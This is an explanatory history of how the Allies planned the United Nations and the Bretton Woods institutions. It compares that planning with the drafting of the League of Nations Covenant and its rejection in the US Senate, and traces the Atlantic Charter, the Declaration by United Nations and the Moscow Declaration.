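# Wartime planning of the United Nations and the Bretton Woods institutions

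## What did the Allies build between 1941 and 1945?

During the Second World War, the Allies wrote the founding texts of three institutions that still exist: the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, and the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, now the oldest part of the World Bank. Officials in Washington and London did most of the drafting, which began before anyone knew how or when the war would end. Delegates finished the texts for the Fund and the Bank more than nine months before Germany surrendered, and fifty governments signed the founding treaty of the United Nations while Japan was still fighting.

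The planners had a precedent in the League of Nations, which began work in 1920 as the first standing organization of states meant to prevent war. Its founding text, the Covenant, was written in haste during the peace conference and formed part of the Treaty of Versailles of 1919. Members promised to respect one another's territory and to bring their disputes to the League before going to war over them. The United States never joined because the Senate refused to consent to the treaty.

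The United Nations replaced the League. Its founding treaty, the Charter, gives every member a seat in a General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding. A smaller Security Council handles matters of war and peace. It can order sanctions or military action, and its decisions bind all members. The Council had eleven seats in 1945, five of them permanent. The permanent members are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France, and any one of them can veto a decision that is not procedural.

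"United Nations" first meant a military alliance, the states that signed the Declaration by United Nations from January 1942 on, and the organization later took the same name. The Atlantic Charter, a short statement of aims that Roosevelt and Churchill issued in August 1941, is a different document from the United Nations Charter of 1945.

The Fund lends to countries that have run short of foreign currency. Kozack and Lauwers (2025), in *How the IMF Finances Itself and Why it Matters*, describe it as a "credit union for countries". Each member has a quota that sets how much it pays in and helps to set how much it may borrow. Quotas also govern votes. Major decisions need 85 percent of the votes, so the United States, which has 16.49 percent today, can block any of them alone (Congressional Research Service, *The International Monetary Fund*, 2025).

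The Bank makes longer-term loans. Its founders intended it primarily to rebuild Europe, but it now lends mainly to middle-income countries. It borrows most of its money on financial markets. According to the World Bank's *International Bank for Reconstruction and Development*, governments have paid in about $14 billion of capital, which has supported more than $500 billion in loans since 1946.

### The failures of the 1930s

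In 1931 Japan invaded Manchuria, in the north-east of China. Germany left the League in 1933. Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and from 1936 German troops moved into the Rhineland, Austria and Czechoslovakia in turn. The League stopped none of this. It imposed economic sanctions on Italy but excluded oil, and it lifted the sanctions once Italy had won.

People already disagreed during the war about why the League of Nations had failed. Some blamed its design, since it had no forces of its own and its Council could act only if its members were unanimous. Others blamed the member governments. According to the Churchill Archive's *The Birth of the United Nations*, a common argument at the time was that the governments had failed more than the League had, because they would not act together when it mattered. Gladwyn Jebb, who ran the British planning for a successor, held a version of this view.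 Van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*, which is based on about twenty hours of reading and describes its conclusions as tentative, quotes his judgment that without agreement among the great powers "no international machine however perfect will ever work".

The second failure was economic, and explaining it requires a few terms. A country runs a trade deficit when it buys more from abroad than it sells there, and a surplus when it sells more than it buys. One country's exports are another's imports, so one country's deficit is matched by surpluses elsewhere. A deficit country has to cover the difference with something foreigners will accept, which in the 1930s meant gold or a reserve currency. A reserve currency is another country's money (then mostly pounds or dollars) that governments and central banks hold for payments abroad. The planners usually spoke of the balance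 of payments, which adds services, interest and capital movements to the trade in goods.

Under a fixed exchange rate a government undertakes to keep its money at a set price in gold or in another currency, and keeping that promise uses up reserves. Suppose the pound stands at four dollars and Britain has a deficit. Importers then offer more pounds for sale than foreigners want to hold, and the Bank of England has to buy the extra pounds with its own gold and dollars to keep the price up. When the stock runs low, the government has a few unpleasant ways out:

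- It can cut spending at home until people import less, which also puts some of them out of work.
- It can ration foreign money, so that nobody may buy dollars without a permit. These are exchange controls.
- It can devalue, that is, lower the official price of its currency.

Devaluation changes the prices of goods traded across the border. If the pound drops from four dollars to three, a British machine priced at £100 costs an American buyer $300 instead of $400, while an American machine priced at $400 costs a British buyer about £133 instead of £100. British factories gain at the expense of American ones. This gives the Americans a reason to devalue too, and once everybody has done so the advantage is gone.

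Ghizoni writes in *Creation of the Bretton Woods System* that governments devalued competitively and restricted trade between the wars, and that the trade restrictions made the Great Depression worse. Many countries also traded in blocs. From 1932 Britain and the countries of its empire charged one another lower tariffs than they charged outsiders, which Washington disliked. In accepting American war supplies under the Lend-Lease program, Churchill agreed in 1942 to cooperate in removing trade barriers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Best Decision*.

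Many people in the 1940s counted the economic quarrels of the previous decade among the causes of the war, according to the World History Encyclopedia. However much those quarrels really contributed, the planners acted on this belief, which explains why they wanted a monetary institution and worked on it at the same time as the one for security. The closing statement of the monetary conference, printed in Teaching American History's *United Nations Monetary and Financial Conference at Bretton Woods* (1944), begins from the same idea, that foreign trade affects how every people lives and so all countries have a stake in how currencies are exchanged.

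The system agreed at that conference kept exchange rates fixed but made them adjustable. Members held their currencies within 1 percent of a set rate to the dollar, and the United States held the dollar at $35 an ounce of gold. Countries with deficits could also borrow from the Fund while they corrected the problem. Ghizoni writes that the system became fully functional in 1958, when currencies became convertible, and ended in 1971, when President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold. The Fund, which had been set up to oversee the system's exchange rates, continued to operate after the system ended.

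### Treaties and executive agreements

In international law, a treaty is any binding agreement between states, whatever its title. Governments commonly sign a treaty first and bind themselves later by ratifying it, which means formally consenting to its text. The Charter, for example, could enter into force only after all five permanent members of the Security Council and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it.

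American law uses the word "treaty" more narrowly, for an agreement that the President may ratify only after two thirds of the senators voting have consented. Strictly speaking, the Senate does not ratify treaties, as the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* points out, though newspapers and politicians have long talked as if it did.

An executive agreement binds the United States under international law without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, distinguishes these agreements by the source of the President's authority: an earlier treaty, the President's own constitutional powers, or an ordinary act of Congress. The last kind, called a congressional-executive agreement, needs only a simple majority in each house. The Senate had 96 members in 1945, so if all of them voted, 33 could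 defeat a treaty, but stopping a bill took about half the chamber. Mulligan cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of American international agreements have been executive agreements. No court has held that they can replace treaties in every case.

President Truman took the Charter to the Senate as a treaty. For the Fund and the Bank, Congress instead passed the *Bretton Woods Agreements Act* (1945), which authorized the President to accept membership. The House passed the bill by 345 votes to 18, as TIME's *Happy Augury?* (1945) reported, and the Senate then passed it by 61 to 16, according to a legislative note in the archive of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The Senate majority was about 79 percent, more than the two-thirds needed to approve a treaty.

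### Chronology

In its legal history of the UN Charter, the United Nations traces its origins to a phrase in the Atlantic Charter about a future "permanent system of general security". American officials had started earlier, when the State Department set up an advisory committee on postwar questions in December 1939, almost two years before the United States entered the war. Most of the dates below for the security organization come from that legal history and from the United Nations' *Preparatory Years*. The figures for Bretton Woods come from American University's *The Importance of Bretton Woods, 80 Years Later* (2024), and the date of the December 1945 signing comes from the U.S. Department of State's *American Foreign Policy*.

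| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August 1941 | Roosevelt and Churchill issue the Atlantic Charter |
| 1 January 1942 | Twenty-six states at war with the Axis sign the Declaration by United Nations; twenty-one more join later |
| 30 October 1943 | In Moscow the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China declare that the world needs a general international organization, the first official document to say so |
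| 1–22 July 1944 | At Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, 730 delegates from 44 countries agree on the Fund and the Bank |
| 21 August – 7 October 1944 | At Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, the same four powers draft proposals for the Charter, which they publish on 9 October |
| 4–11 February 1945 | At Yalta, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settle the voting rule for the Security Council |
| 12 April 1945 | Roosevelt dies; Harry Truman succeeds him and keeps to the conference date |
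| 25 April 1945 | The San Francisco conference on the Charter opens |
| 8 May 1945 | The war in Europe ends |
| 26 June 1945 | Fifty states sign the Charter; Poland signs later as the fifty-first founding member |
| 31 July 1945 | The Bretton Woods Agreements Act becomes law in the United States |
| 2 September 1945 | Japan signs its surrender |
| 24 October 1945 | The Charter enters into force |
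| 27 December 1945 | Governments sign the Articles of Agreement of the Fund and the Bank in Washington, and the Fund comes into existence |

### The main people

- Franklin D. Roosevelt, President of the United States from 1933 until his death, coined the name "United Nations" and backed the planning from the top.
- Cordell Hull, his Secretary of State until late 1944, took the proposals to members of Congress to win over both parties, as the Jewish Virtual Library's *The United States and the Founding of the United Nations* describes, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1945.
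- Sumner Welles, Hull's deputy as Under Secretary of State, directed much of the department's early postwar planning until he resigned in 1943.
- Leo Pasvolsky, a State Department official, led the American drafting of the Charter.
- Henry Morgenthau, Secretary of the Treasury, presided over the Bretton Woods conference.
- Harry Dexter White, the Treasury's chief international economist, wrote the American plan for postwar money.
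- John Maynard Keynes, the best-known economist of his day and an adviser to the British Treasury, wrote the British one.
- Gladwyn Jebb, a British Foreign Office official, later served as the first Acting Secretary-General of the United Nations.
- Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator from Michigan, joined the American delegation to San Francisco, where the administration badly wanted a leading Republican on its side.

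### Did the early drafting matter?

Advance planning here means drafting an institution's text and rules before governments are ready to adopt them. Officials did this on a large scale in the 1940s, and the United States was a member of the resulting institutions from the start. The League's text was written in a hurry after the fighting had stopped, and the United States never joined. This contrast suggests, but does not prove, that early planning helped secure American membership.

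The comparison with the League of Nations is imperfect. President Wilson also had experts at work during the First World War, a group of about 150 known as the Inquiry, so the League did not start from nothing. The planners of the 1940s also had advantages unrelated to their drafts: a failed League to learn from, a wartime alliance that already met and bargained, and American voters whom Pearl Harbor had presumably made less isolationist. Their success was also limited. Vetoes blocked the Security Council for much of the Cold War, and the exchange-rate system lasted less than thirty years. But governments adopted the planners' texts, the great powers joined the United Nations, and the institutions survived.

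Van der Merwe and Hadshar studied this history to learn how earlier international agreements came about, because many people imagine that advanced artificial intelligence will at some point lead to one. The example's value for AI, or for any other subject on which governments are not yet ready to agree, depends on whether drafting early caused the success of 1945 or whether the war and American power would have produced it anyway. If early drafting did help, the example's value also depends on whether the same method would work without a world war.

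## Why did the League of Nations Covenant of 1919 fail in the US Senate?

The Covenant formed the first 26 articles of the Treaty of Versailles, so senators had to vote on the League and the peace with Germany together. The Senate refused its consent in November 1919 and again in March 1920. Officials had been drafting for nearly a year before a commission met in Paris to write the Covenant, and the promise that senators disliked most came from those earlier drafts. This weakens the common explanation that the Covenant failed because it was written in haste, although the commission did produce it in ten meetings between 3 and 14 February 1919, while its members were also negotiating the rest of the settlement.

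### From the Phillimore report to the Paris commission

In January 1918 the British government appointed a committee under Lord Phillimore, a judge, to examine proposals for a league. The committee reported on 20 March. The British Cabinet did not discuss the report until 24 December, six weeks after the armistice, but President Wilson had received a copy well before then. Colonel Edward House, a friend who advised Wilson without holding public office, wrote his own draft at Wilson's request, and Wilson rewrote it.

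More versions followed in Paris. Wilson revised his text after reading a pamphlet by Jan Smuts, a South African general in the British delegation, and again after comments from General Tasker Bliss, one of the American delegates, and David Hunter Miller, the delegation's legal adviser. He also discussed it with Lord Robert Cecil, who handled League questions for Britain and had his own plan. Florence Wilson's *Documentary History of the Treaty of Peace* quotes the President telling the other Allied leaders on 21 January 1919 that his draft was a "compound of various suggestions". Shoemaker's *Woodrow Wilson's Contribution to the Covenant of the League of Nations* (1936) similarly describes him as more an editor than an author.

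Miller and his British counterpart, Cecil Hurst, then combined the American and British ideas in one text. Wilson disliked the result and wrote yet another draft, but the commission worked from the Hurst-Miller draft, according to The Spectator's *The League of Nations*, a 1928 review of Miller's book. Wilson chaired the commission, which met in House's rooms at the Hotel Crillon. Each of the five great powers (the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan) sent two delegates, and the smaller states sent nine between them.

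The objections that would matter in Washington hardly came up before March. The longest arguments were over matters that divided the governments drafting the Covenant. The draft gave the great powers five seats on the League's Council and everyone else two. The smaller states objected and settled for four. The clause on armaments took even more effort, because France wanted international control of national forces and a standing military staff, and Britain and the United States refused both.

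The conference accepted the draft on 14 February and published it to invite criticism. On 20 and 21 March the drafters heard from thirteen neutral states. The commission met five more times, and the conference adopted the final text on 28 April.

### What the Inquiry contributed

Wilson's research group, the Inquiry, worked from the autumn of 1917 until the conference convened in January 1919. House supervised it, and his brother-in-law, Sidney Mezes, directed it. According to the Center for Research Libraries' description of its records, the group mainly studied the geography, ethnic groups, economics, history and politics of Europe. Its experts collected the information American negotiators would need to argue about borders.

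The State Department's *List of Papers*, which summarizes the correspondence of the Inquiry, Wilson's peace-planning group, shows that the group did not run smoothly. In May 1918 its secretary, the journalist Walter Lippmann, complained that it lacked people good enough to deal with Russia, the Balkans, Turkey and Africa. In July the geographer Isaiah Bowman blamed its loose organization for confusion. On 29 October, two weeks before the armistice, Wilson rejected Edward House's plan for reorganizing it as too ambitious and predicted that the peace conference would probably settle only the main issues.

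Van der Merwe and Hadshar credit the Inquiry with drafting the League "in significant part". Florence Wilson's account of the successive drafts does not support this. She traces the text through Phillimore, House, the President, Smuts and Cecil, and does not mention the Inquiry. Its members did have some influence as individuals. Miller, who co-wrote the Hurst-Miller draft, had been the group's treasurer and one of its experts on international law, according to Glant's study of its staff. The idea of a territorial guarantee also reached the Inquiry. In November 1917 Mezes asked the State Department for the text of an agreement once considered with the other American republics, under which the parties would have guaranteed one another's sovereignty and territory. He meant to turn its principles into a general plan for the Inquiry to study.

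### Article 10 and the unanimity rule

Under Article 10, League members undertook to "respect and preserve" one another's territory and political independence against outside aggression. Respecting a neighbor's territory only required a state not to attack it, but preserving it required the state to act if a third country attacked. The Council would then advise members how to fulfil their obligation.

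The commission that drafted the Covenant included the guarantee in Article 10 deliberately. In February 1919 Robert Cecil moved to strike out the promise to preserve members' territory against aggression, which would have left only the promise not to attack. The other delegates voted him down. Wilson added the sentence directing the Council to advise on how members should meet the obligation. The guarantee covered only "external" aggression, so it did not apply to revolts within a member's borders.

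Decisions of the Council, and of the Assembly of all members, generally required a unanimous vote. Cecil proposed this rule, and the commission accepted it with little discussion. As a permanent member of the Council, the United States could therefore have blocked almost any decision.

If Bulgaria, which was not a founding member, had attacked Greece, which was, the Council would have met to advise on a response. The American delegate could have blocked any advice by voting against sending troops. But the United States would still have promised to preserve Greek territory, and Greece could have questioned whether that promise meant anything. Defenders of the Covenant emphasized the vote and opponents the promise. A senator who believed that only Congress could take the country to war had reason to worry about such a standing promise, even if nobody could enforce it.

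### The amendments of the spring

According to Lansing's *The Peace Negotiations*, Wilson returned home between the two rounds of drafting, landing at Boston on 24 February and sailing from New York on 5 March. On the night before the congressional session ended on 4 March, Henry Cabot Lodge, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, read out a statement that became known as the round robin. Thirty-seven Republican senators and senators-elect had signed it, enough to defeat a treaty. They declared that they could not accept the Covenant in its existing form and wanted to make peace with Germany before considering a league.

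Wilson went back to Paris and asked for changes on three points:

- The Monroe Doctrine, the American policy since 1823 of keeping European powers from interfering in the Americas. A new article confirmed that the Covenant did not affect regional understandings of this kind.
- Domestic matters, which for many senators meant immigration and tariffs. If the Council found that a dispute fell within one country's domestic jurisdiction, it could make no recommendation.
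- Withdrawal. Wilson first proposed that members could leave after ten years, on one year's notice. The commission settled on two years' notice at any time, provided that the departing member had met its obligations.

The clause on the Monroe Doctrine was the hardest to get. The French delegates feared that it would keep America from helping Europe, and Wilson refused the several rewordings they offered. Honduras asked for a definition of the doctrine. Wilson told his critics that the Covenant was the doctrine's logical extension.

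American lawyers had anticipated some of this. During the winter Miller and Scott sent Lansing, then Secretary of State, a draft treaty for a league with 46 articles (*Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States*). It let members leave by giving notice and closed the American continents to future colonization, which is the oldest part of the Monroe Doctrine. Members promised not to violate one another's territory and to break off official relations with any member that did, but they did not promise to defend anybody. This draft might have fared badly in the Senate too, because a majority vote would have settled whether a country had broken its promise, and the United States had no guaranteed seat on the smaller committee that could overturn such votes.

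### The fight in Washington

Wilson asked voters for a mandate in the November 1918 elections, but the Republicans won both houses of Congress. Lodge became majority leader and chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, through which the treaty had to pass. Wilson took no senators with him to Paris, which offended the Senate, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles*. The only Republican among the five American delegates was Henry White, a retired diplomat with little influence in his party.

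Wilson could have taken prominent Republicans who favored a league to Paris. Shoemaker describes the League to Enforce Peace, a society founded in Philadelphia in 1915 to campaign for a world court, a council and a congress of nations. Former President Taft was one of its leaders, and Elihu Root, a former Secretary of State, helped it. Theodore Roosevelt had called in 1910 for a "League of Peace" that would use force if necessary. Republican opposition to a league was therefore not fixed in advance, although having Taft or Root in Paris might not have persuaded Lodge.

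Opponents' motives included fear of foreign influence, dislike of the costs, and resentment at a President who seemed to be taking over foreign policy, according to Haynes and Ignatieff's *Mobilizing Public Support for the United Nations*. Miles Poindexter of Washington state argued that membership would entangle Americans in the conflicts of Asia, Africa and Europe. He belonged to the Irreconcilables, who would accept no version of the League. Many other Republicans were Reservationists, willing to join on conditions.

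Lodge put the conditions into fourteen reservations. A reservation limits what one country accepts when it ratifies a treaty, without changing the text for the others. Several of them covered points that Wilson had reopened in Paris and let the United States judge those points for itself. Under the Covenant, a member could leave only if it had met its obligations. The reservation that the Senate adopted by 50 votes to 35 on 8 November 1919 let the United States alone decide whether it had, and allowed Congress to give notice by a concurrent resolution, which the President cannot veto. Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 75* gives the text of this reservation. Others claimed the same right of judgment over domestic matters and the Monroe Doctrine.

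The reservation on Article 10 went furthest. According to Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 261*, senators voted 54 to 26 in March 1920 for wording under which the United States assumed no obligation to preserve any country's territory or independence by military force or economic pressure. This removed the promise to preserve territory and independence but kept the promise to respect them, which is close to what Cecil had proposed a year earlier.

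Wilson rejected the reservations. He took his case to the public on a speaking tour of the West in September 1919, cut it short, and suffered a stroke that left him incapacitated. Teaching American History's *Wilson's Failure?* describes how he urged Democratic senators to vote against any version with amendments or reservations. Most did so in November, and the Irreconcilables voted with them. The Republicans then helped defeat the treaty without reservations.

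| Vote | Version | For | Against | Needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1919 | With Lodge's reservations | 39 | 55 | 63 |
| November 1919 | Without reservations | 38 | 53 | 61 |
| 19 March 1920 | With reservations | 49 | 35 | 56 |

The November figures come from the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, which reverses the March result, giving it as 35 to 49. A majority voted for the treaty in March, so the correct order is 49 to 35. The New York Times front page reproduced as *Senate Defeats Versailles Peace Treaty with a Vote of 49 to 35* (1920) gives it correctly.

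In November, 39 senators voted for the League on Lodge's terms and 38 on Wilson's. A few may have voted for both, but the groups can hardly have overlapped much, given Wilson's instructions. More than 70 of the 96 senators were apparently willing for the United States to join the League in some form, and 64 votes would have been enough even if every senator had voted. In March, the treaty would have passed if seven senators had changed sides. The United States made a separate peace with Germany in August 1921.

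### Was it haste?

Haste explains the gaps in the February text fairly well, since the commission had twelve days to satisfy fourteen governments and was unlikely to spend much of that time on the Monroe Doctrine. The gaps did some damage, because Wilson had to ask for concessions on a text that the conference had already accepted, and 37 Republicans had signed a refusal before he could offer them anything better. But Miller and Scott's draft already covered withdrawal and the Americas that winter, so there had been time to consider both. The commission filled the gaps by the end of April, more than six months before the Senate voted.

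The defeat had more to do with Article 10, which the drafters had considered and kept, and with Wilson's refusal to let the Senate qualify it. Another month of drafting in Paris would not have changed either. Wilson might have bargained if he had not had a stroke, but his earlier conduct gives little reason to think so.

Much of the hurry came from Wilson's decision to put the Covenant inside the peace treaty, which meant the drafters had to finish it by the time the peace was ready. Lansing opposed this. He objected to the Covenant's elaborate form and wanted the conference to adopt a resolution on the League instead. He also complained that the American delegates never had a definite program to follow. His book defends his own conduct, and he wrote it after Wilson forced him out of office in February 1920, but he has a point about the drawbacks of joining the two documents. Senators who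 might have tolerated the League also had to accept the rest of the treaty, including the transfer to Japan of German rights in the Chinese province of Shantung. Lansing recalled that his disagreement with Wilson over Shantung attracted more public comment than their quarrel over the League.

Wilson joined the Covenant to the peace treaty because senators could otherwise have approved the peace and let a separate league treaty die in committee. The round robin looked rather like an invitation to do that. Shoemaker reports wide agreement that the League would never have entered the treaty without Wilson's persistence. Nobody can know whether a separate Covenant, sent to the Senate a year later, would have done better.

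Preparation for the Covenant also failed in another way. Between March 1918 and February 1919, a handful of British and American officials passed drafts among themselves without involving the senators whose consent the treaty needed. Senators and the public first saw a text on 14 February, when the conference had already accepted it.

### What officials of the 1940s concluded

Planners during the Second World War studied this episode closely. In 1942 the State Department began to publish the American records of the Paris conference, so officials could read the Inquiry's memoranda and Miller and Scott's draft while they worked on a new organization. The preface to the first volume, *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States* (1942), opens with Roosevelt's statement to Congress that "this time" the Allies would make the peace secure as well as win the war.

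According to Haynes and Ignatieff, teams of diplomats spent the years from 1942 to 1945 reviewing the League's failures and drafting remedies. Together with van der Merwe and Hadshar's research note, their study attributes these conclusions to Roosevelt's administration:

- Involve Congress, and Republicans in particular, before the text is final. Officials briefed congressional leaders behind closed doors from the beginning.
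- Prepare public opinion before the Senate debate starts, a task that the State Department had never taken on.
- Give the organization military force. France had asked for a permanent military staff in 1919, and the planners of 1944 proposed a committee much like it.
- Make sure that the United States joins. Roosevelt thought that American membership would be the essential difference between the League and its successor.
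- Move quickly. He hoped to have the Charter before the Senate while Germany was still fighting.

The planners also concluded that the United States needed a veto. Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that Congress insisted on one and blamed its absence for the rejection of the League. That explanation is doubtful, because the unanimity rule already gave the United States a veto over most Council decisions, though not in disputes to which it was a party, where its vote would not count. The Reservationists mainly objected to the promise in Article 10, which a Council vote could not cancel.

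## What did the Allies promise before they designed any institution?

In 1919 US senators had a definite promise to vote against, the guarantee in Article 10 of the League of Nations Covenant. During the next war the Allies were slower to make promises of that kind. Before they published any design for a new organization, they issued three main statements of aims: the Atlantic Charter, the Declaration by United Nations and the Moscow Declaration. The great powers committed themselves to an organization only in the last of these, and they left its structure open.

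### How Roosevelt and Churchill drafted the Atlantic Charter

Roosevelt and Churchill met on warships off Newfoundland in August 1941, when Britain was at war and the United States was still neutral. Roosevelt suggested a joint declaration of principles, and Churchill gave him a draft on 10 August. Churchill (1941) included the successive drafts in a memorandum he wrote for his War Cabinet on 20 August.

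| Version | Postwar security |
|---|---|
| Churchill's draft, 10 August | Peace secured "by effective international organisation" |
| Roosevelt's redraft, morning of 11 August | Disarmament of threatening nations, with no mention of an organization |
| Churchill's addition, later on 11 August | Disarmament "pending the establishment of a wider and more permanent system of general security" |
| Published text, 14 August | The same, without the word "more" |

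Wertheim (2019), in *Instrumental Internationalism*, writes that Roosevelt struck out Churchill's phrase and watered it down to the final wording. Roosevelt did drop the phrase, but Churchill said the replacement was his own. By his account, he told Roosevelt that people in England would be disappointed if the declaration did not mention an international organization, and Roosevelt then accepted the extra clause. Churchill had some reason to show his Cabinet that he had won a point, but O'Sullivan, in *Sumner Welles, Postwar Planning and the Quest for a New World Order*, also describes Roosevelt as giving way to persuasion.

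*Remembering the Atlantic Charter* (Patrick, 2011) emphasizes domestic politics in explaining why Roosevelt opposed mentioning an international organization in the Charter. He feared that it would create "suspicions and oppositions" at home. But Welles's record of the talks suggests that Roosevelt also disliked the idea itself. He told Welles that nothing could be more futile than to bring back a body like the League's Assembly, and that the United States and Britain should police the world after the war. Welles replied that the smaller countries would need somewhere to speak, if only as a safety valve, but Roosevelt did not change his mind. When Welles's memoranda became public, Time's *Pearl Harbor for Roosevelt Historians* called them awkward for biographers of a man known for promoting the United Nations.

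The published text had eight points:

1. The United States and Britain want no new territory.
2. Borders should change only as the people concerned freely wish.
3. All peoples may choose their form of government, and those who have lost sovereign rights and self-government by force should recover them.
4. All states should have equal access to trade and raw materials, "with due respect for their existing obligations".
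5. Nations should work together for better labor standards, economic progress and social security, a point that the British Cabinet requested.
6. The peace should let everyone live in safety, free from fear and want.
7. Everyone should be able to cross the seas freely.
8. Nations must give up the use of force, and aggressors must disarm until a wider security system exists.

The qualification in point four protected the British Empire's preferential tariffs. Welles had wanted access "without discrimination", and the United States renewed that demand in Article VII of the 1942 Lend-Lease agreement.

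Neither leader signed the Charter, and it was not a treaty, so the Senate had nothing to vote on. Roosevelt had also wanted to announce that the military talks involved no commitments beyond those Congress had authorized. Churchill talked him out of stressing this, because he thought Germany would exploit it. In private, Churchill told his Cabinet that point eight was a "plain and bold intimation" that the Americans would help to police the world after the war.

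### Did self-determination apply to colonies?

Churchill's draft acknowledged the right of "all peoples" to choose their government. The American redraft added a wish to see self-government restored to those who had lost it by force. O'Sullivan reads the addition as an attempt by Welles to include the colonies, and notes that a few days before the conference Welles had suggested that Roosevelt raise Indian independence with Churchill privately.

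Churchill asked for the words "sovereign rights and" before "self-government". O'Sullivan thinks he clearly meant to exempt the British Empire. Presumably he reasoned that countries such as Norway and Poland had sovereign rights to recover, whereas Britain did not regard its colonies as states whose sovereignty it had taken. The change seems to have caused little argument at the time. Churchill told his Cabinet that the main difficulties had been over trade and the security clause.

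The addition did not settle the question, since "all peoples" remained in the first half of the sentence. Welles interpreted the Charter more broadly in his speeches, and the clause soon embarrassed Britain, which faced growing opposition to its rule in India and Burma. Independence movements elsewhere also appealed to it, a use its authors had not intended, according to Teaching American History's *The Atlantic Charter*.

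### The Declaration by United Nations

Three weeks after Pearl Harbor, the Allies turned the Atlantic Charter into a common statement of war aims. The governments that signed the Declaration by United Nations endorsed the Charter's principles and made two pledges:

- to use all their military and economic resources against the Axis countries with which they were at war
- to cooperate with the other signatories and make no separate armistice or peace

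The pledges came first in the drafting. A State Department list of wartime papers describes a draft of 14 December 1941 only as a promise to use full resources and make no separate peace. The finished Declaration by United Nations refers to a postwar organization only indirectly, through the Atlantic Charter.

The words "with which such government is at war" allowed the Soviet Union to sign without committing itself to fight Japan. Casey, the Australian minister in Washington, pointed out to the Americans that under the draft no signatory could make peace until a country such as Haiti or Panama agreed. The Americans admitted this, but said that the Latin American republics would certainly follow the United States.

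The Allies prepared the Declaration by United Nations quickly. Curtin (1941), the Australian prime minister, cabled on 30 December that his government had not heard of the proposal before, and agreed to it in the same message. Roosevelt, Churchill and the Soviet and Chinese representatives signed on 1 January 1942. Representatives of the other 22 governments then signed in front of Adolf Berle, an Assistant Secretary of State. Canada's minister had received his government's authority only by telephone, which Berle accepted.

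Deciding who could sign was harder. Britain wanted India on the list, although Curtin doubted that a country without self-government belonged there. India's representative signed for "The Government of India", then telephoned to have the first words removed, and Berle records in *Memorandum of Conversation* that he and a colleague erased them. India thus endorsed a Charter with a self-government clause that Churchill had apparently worded to exclude India. Denmark could not sign because its government was not at war. According to Casey, the Americans kept out the Free French, who were still fighting under General de Gaulle, because they were not a government and because Washington still hoped to strengthen the Vichy regime in France. As a partial remedy, the United States offered a few days later to receive statements of support for the principles from authorities that were not governments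 (Hansard, 1942).

Of the 21 governments that joined later, three did so in 1942, five in 1943 and two, including France, in 1944, according to the United Nations' *Origin and Evolution*. The other eleven, among them Turkey, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, joined between 7 February and 1 March 1945. At Yalta in February, the great powers had agreed to invite to San Francisco the existing United Nations and any associated countries that declared war on the Axis by 1 March. Germany surrendered about ten weeks after that deadline, so military help can hardly have been the purpose of the requirement. Joining the wartime pledge had become a condition for attending a conference about the postwar peace, although the conference made an exception for Denmark, which was still occupied when the meeting opened.

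### The Moscow Declaration

On 30 October 1943 Secretary of State Hull signed a declaration in Moscow with his British and Soviet counterparts, Anthony Eden and Vyacheslav Molotov. The Chinese ambassador, Foo Ping-sheung, signed for China. The four governments recognized in its fourth article the need to establish a general international organization "at the earliest practicable date". The organization would be based on the sovereign equality of all peace-loving states and be open to all of them, large and small.

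American officials had a tentative draft of a four-power declaration dated 11 August, eleven weeks before the signing. *Memorandum for the Secretary* (Pasvolsky, 1943) lists it along with a draft protocol for the transition after the war.

The other articles dealt mostly with the period before the organization existed. The four powers promised to continue their wartime cooperation in peacetime, to consult one another, and other Allies when necessary, about joint action, and to work toward an agreement on regulating armaments. They also promised not to use their forces in other countries after the war except for the purposes of the declaration and "after joint consultation". This last promise required only consultation, so a government could still act over its allies' objections.

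The four powers had now agreed in writing that there should be an organization. The Soviet Union signed even though Stalin, like Churchill by this time, had been thinking of regional arrangements instead. The four powers did not say who would sit on a council, how it would vote or what forces it would command. They also did not explain how sovereign equality would fit with a leading role for themselves.

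### Did these statements lead to the United Nations?

The United Nations has given three starting points for its history. Its legal history begins with the Atlantic Charter, its yearbook calls the Declaration of 1942 the first landmark, and a United Nations report (1946) states that the idea "first took formal shape" at the Moscow conference, which it misdates to 1944.

Historians disagree about how directly the Atlantic Charter led to the United Nations. Wertheim quotes two who see a fairly direct connection. Elizabeth Borgwardt, in *A New Deal for the World* (2005), writes that the Atlantic Charter "prefigured" the collective security of the United Nations Charter. Dan Plesch, in *America, Hitler and the UN* (2011), argues that the organization grew out of the Declaration by United Nations, which in turn built on the Atlantic Charter. Patrick claims only that the Atlantic Charter inspired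 the people who later designed the institutions.

Wertheim objects that this reads the outcome back into the early texts, which did not name an organization. Roosevelt did not want one in 1941 and was still unconvinced when Welles sent him a sketch in April 1942. He had come to support the idea by March 1943, after a two-hour meeting with Welles in January. Wertheim also thinks the Atlantic Charter helped the idea of a world organization mainly by disappointing people. Planners at the Council on Foreign Relations, a private body then working on postwar questions for the State Department, concluded that the Charter had failed to impress Congress and the public. They worried that policing by Britain and America alone would look imperialistic. Twelve days after the Charter appeared, they held their first long discussion of international organization since the fall of France. This account is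 part of his larger argument that Washington wanted a world body as an instrument of American leadership.

The drafting record supports Wertheim's view of Roosevelt. If Roosevelt had only been worried about Congress, he would have had little reason to dismiss the idea of an international organization in confidential talks too, or to hold out against Welles for another year and a half. The Declaration of 1942 is also poor evidence that the early promises led directly to the later organization, because it began as a military pledge. It did give that organization its name and most of its founding members.

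Wertheim goes too far in treating point eight of the Atlantic Charter as a rejection of world organization. Churchill proposed the wording to make up for the Charter's failure to mention such an organization. Welles had called publicly for "an association of nations" on 22 July 1941, three weeks before the Charter, in a speech that O'Sullivan believes Roosevelt almost certainly approved. That November, Welles presented the Charter as a continuation of Woodrow Wilson's work in a speech at Wilson's tomb. Officials who wanted an organization could therefore point to a text that the President had already accepted.

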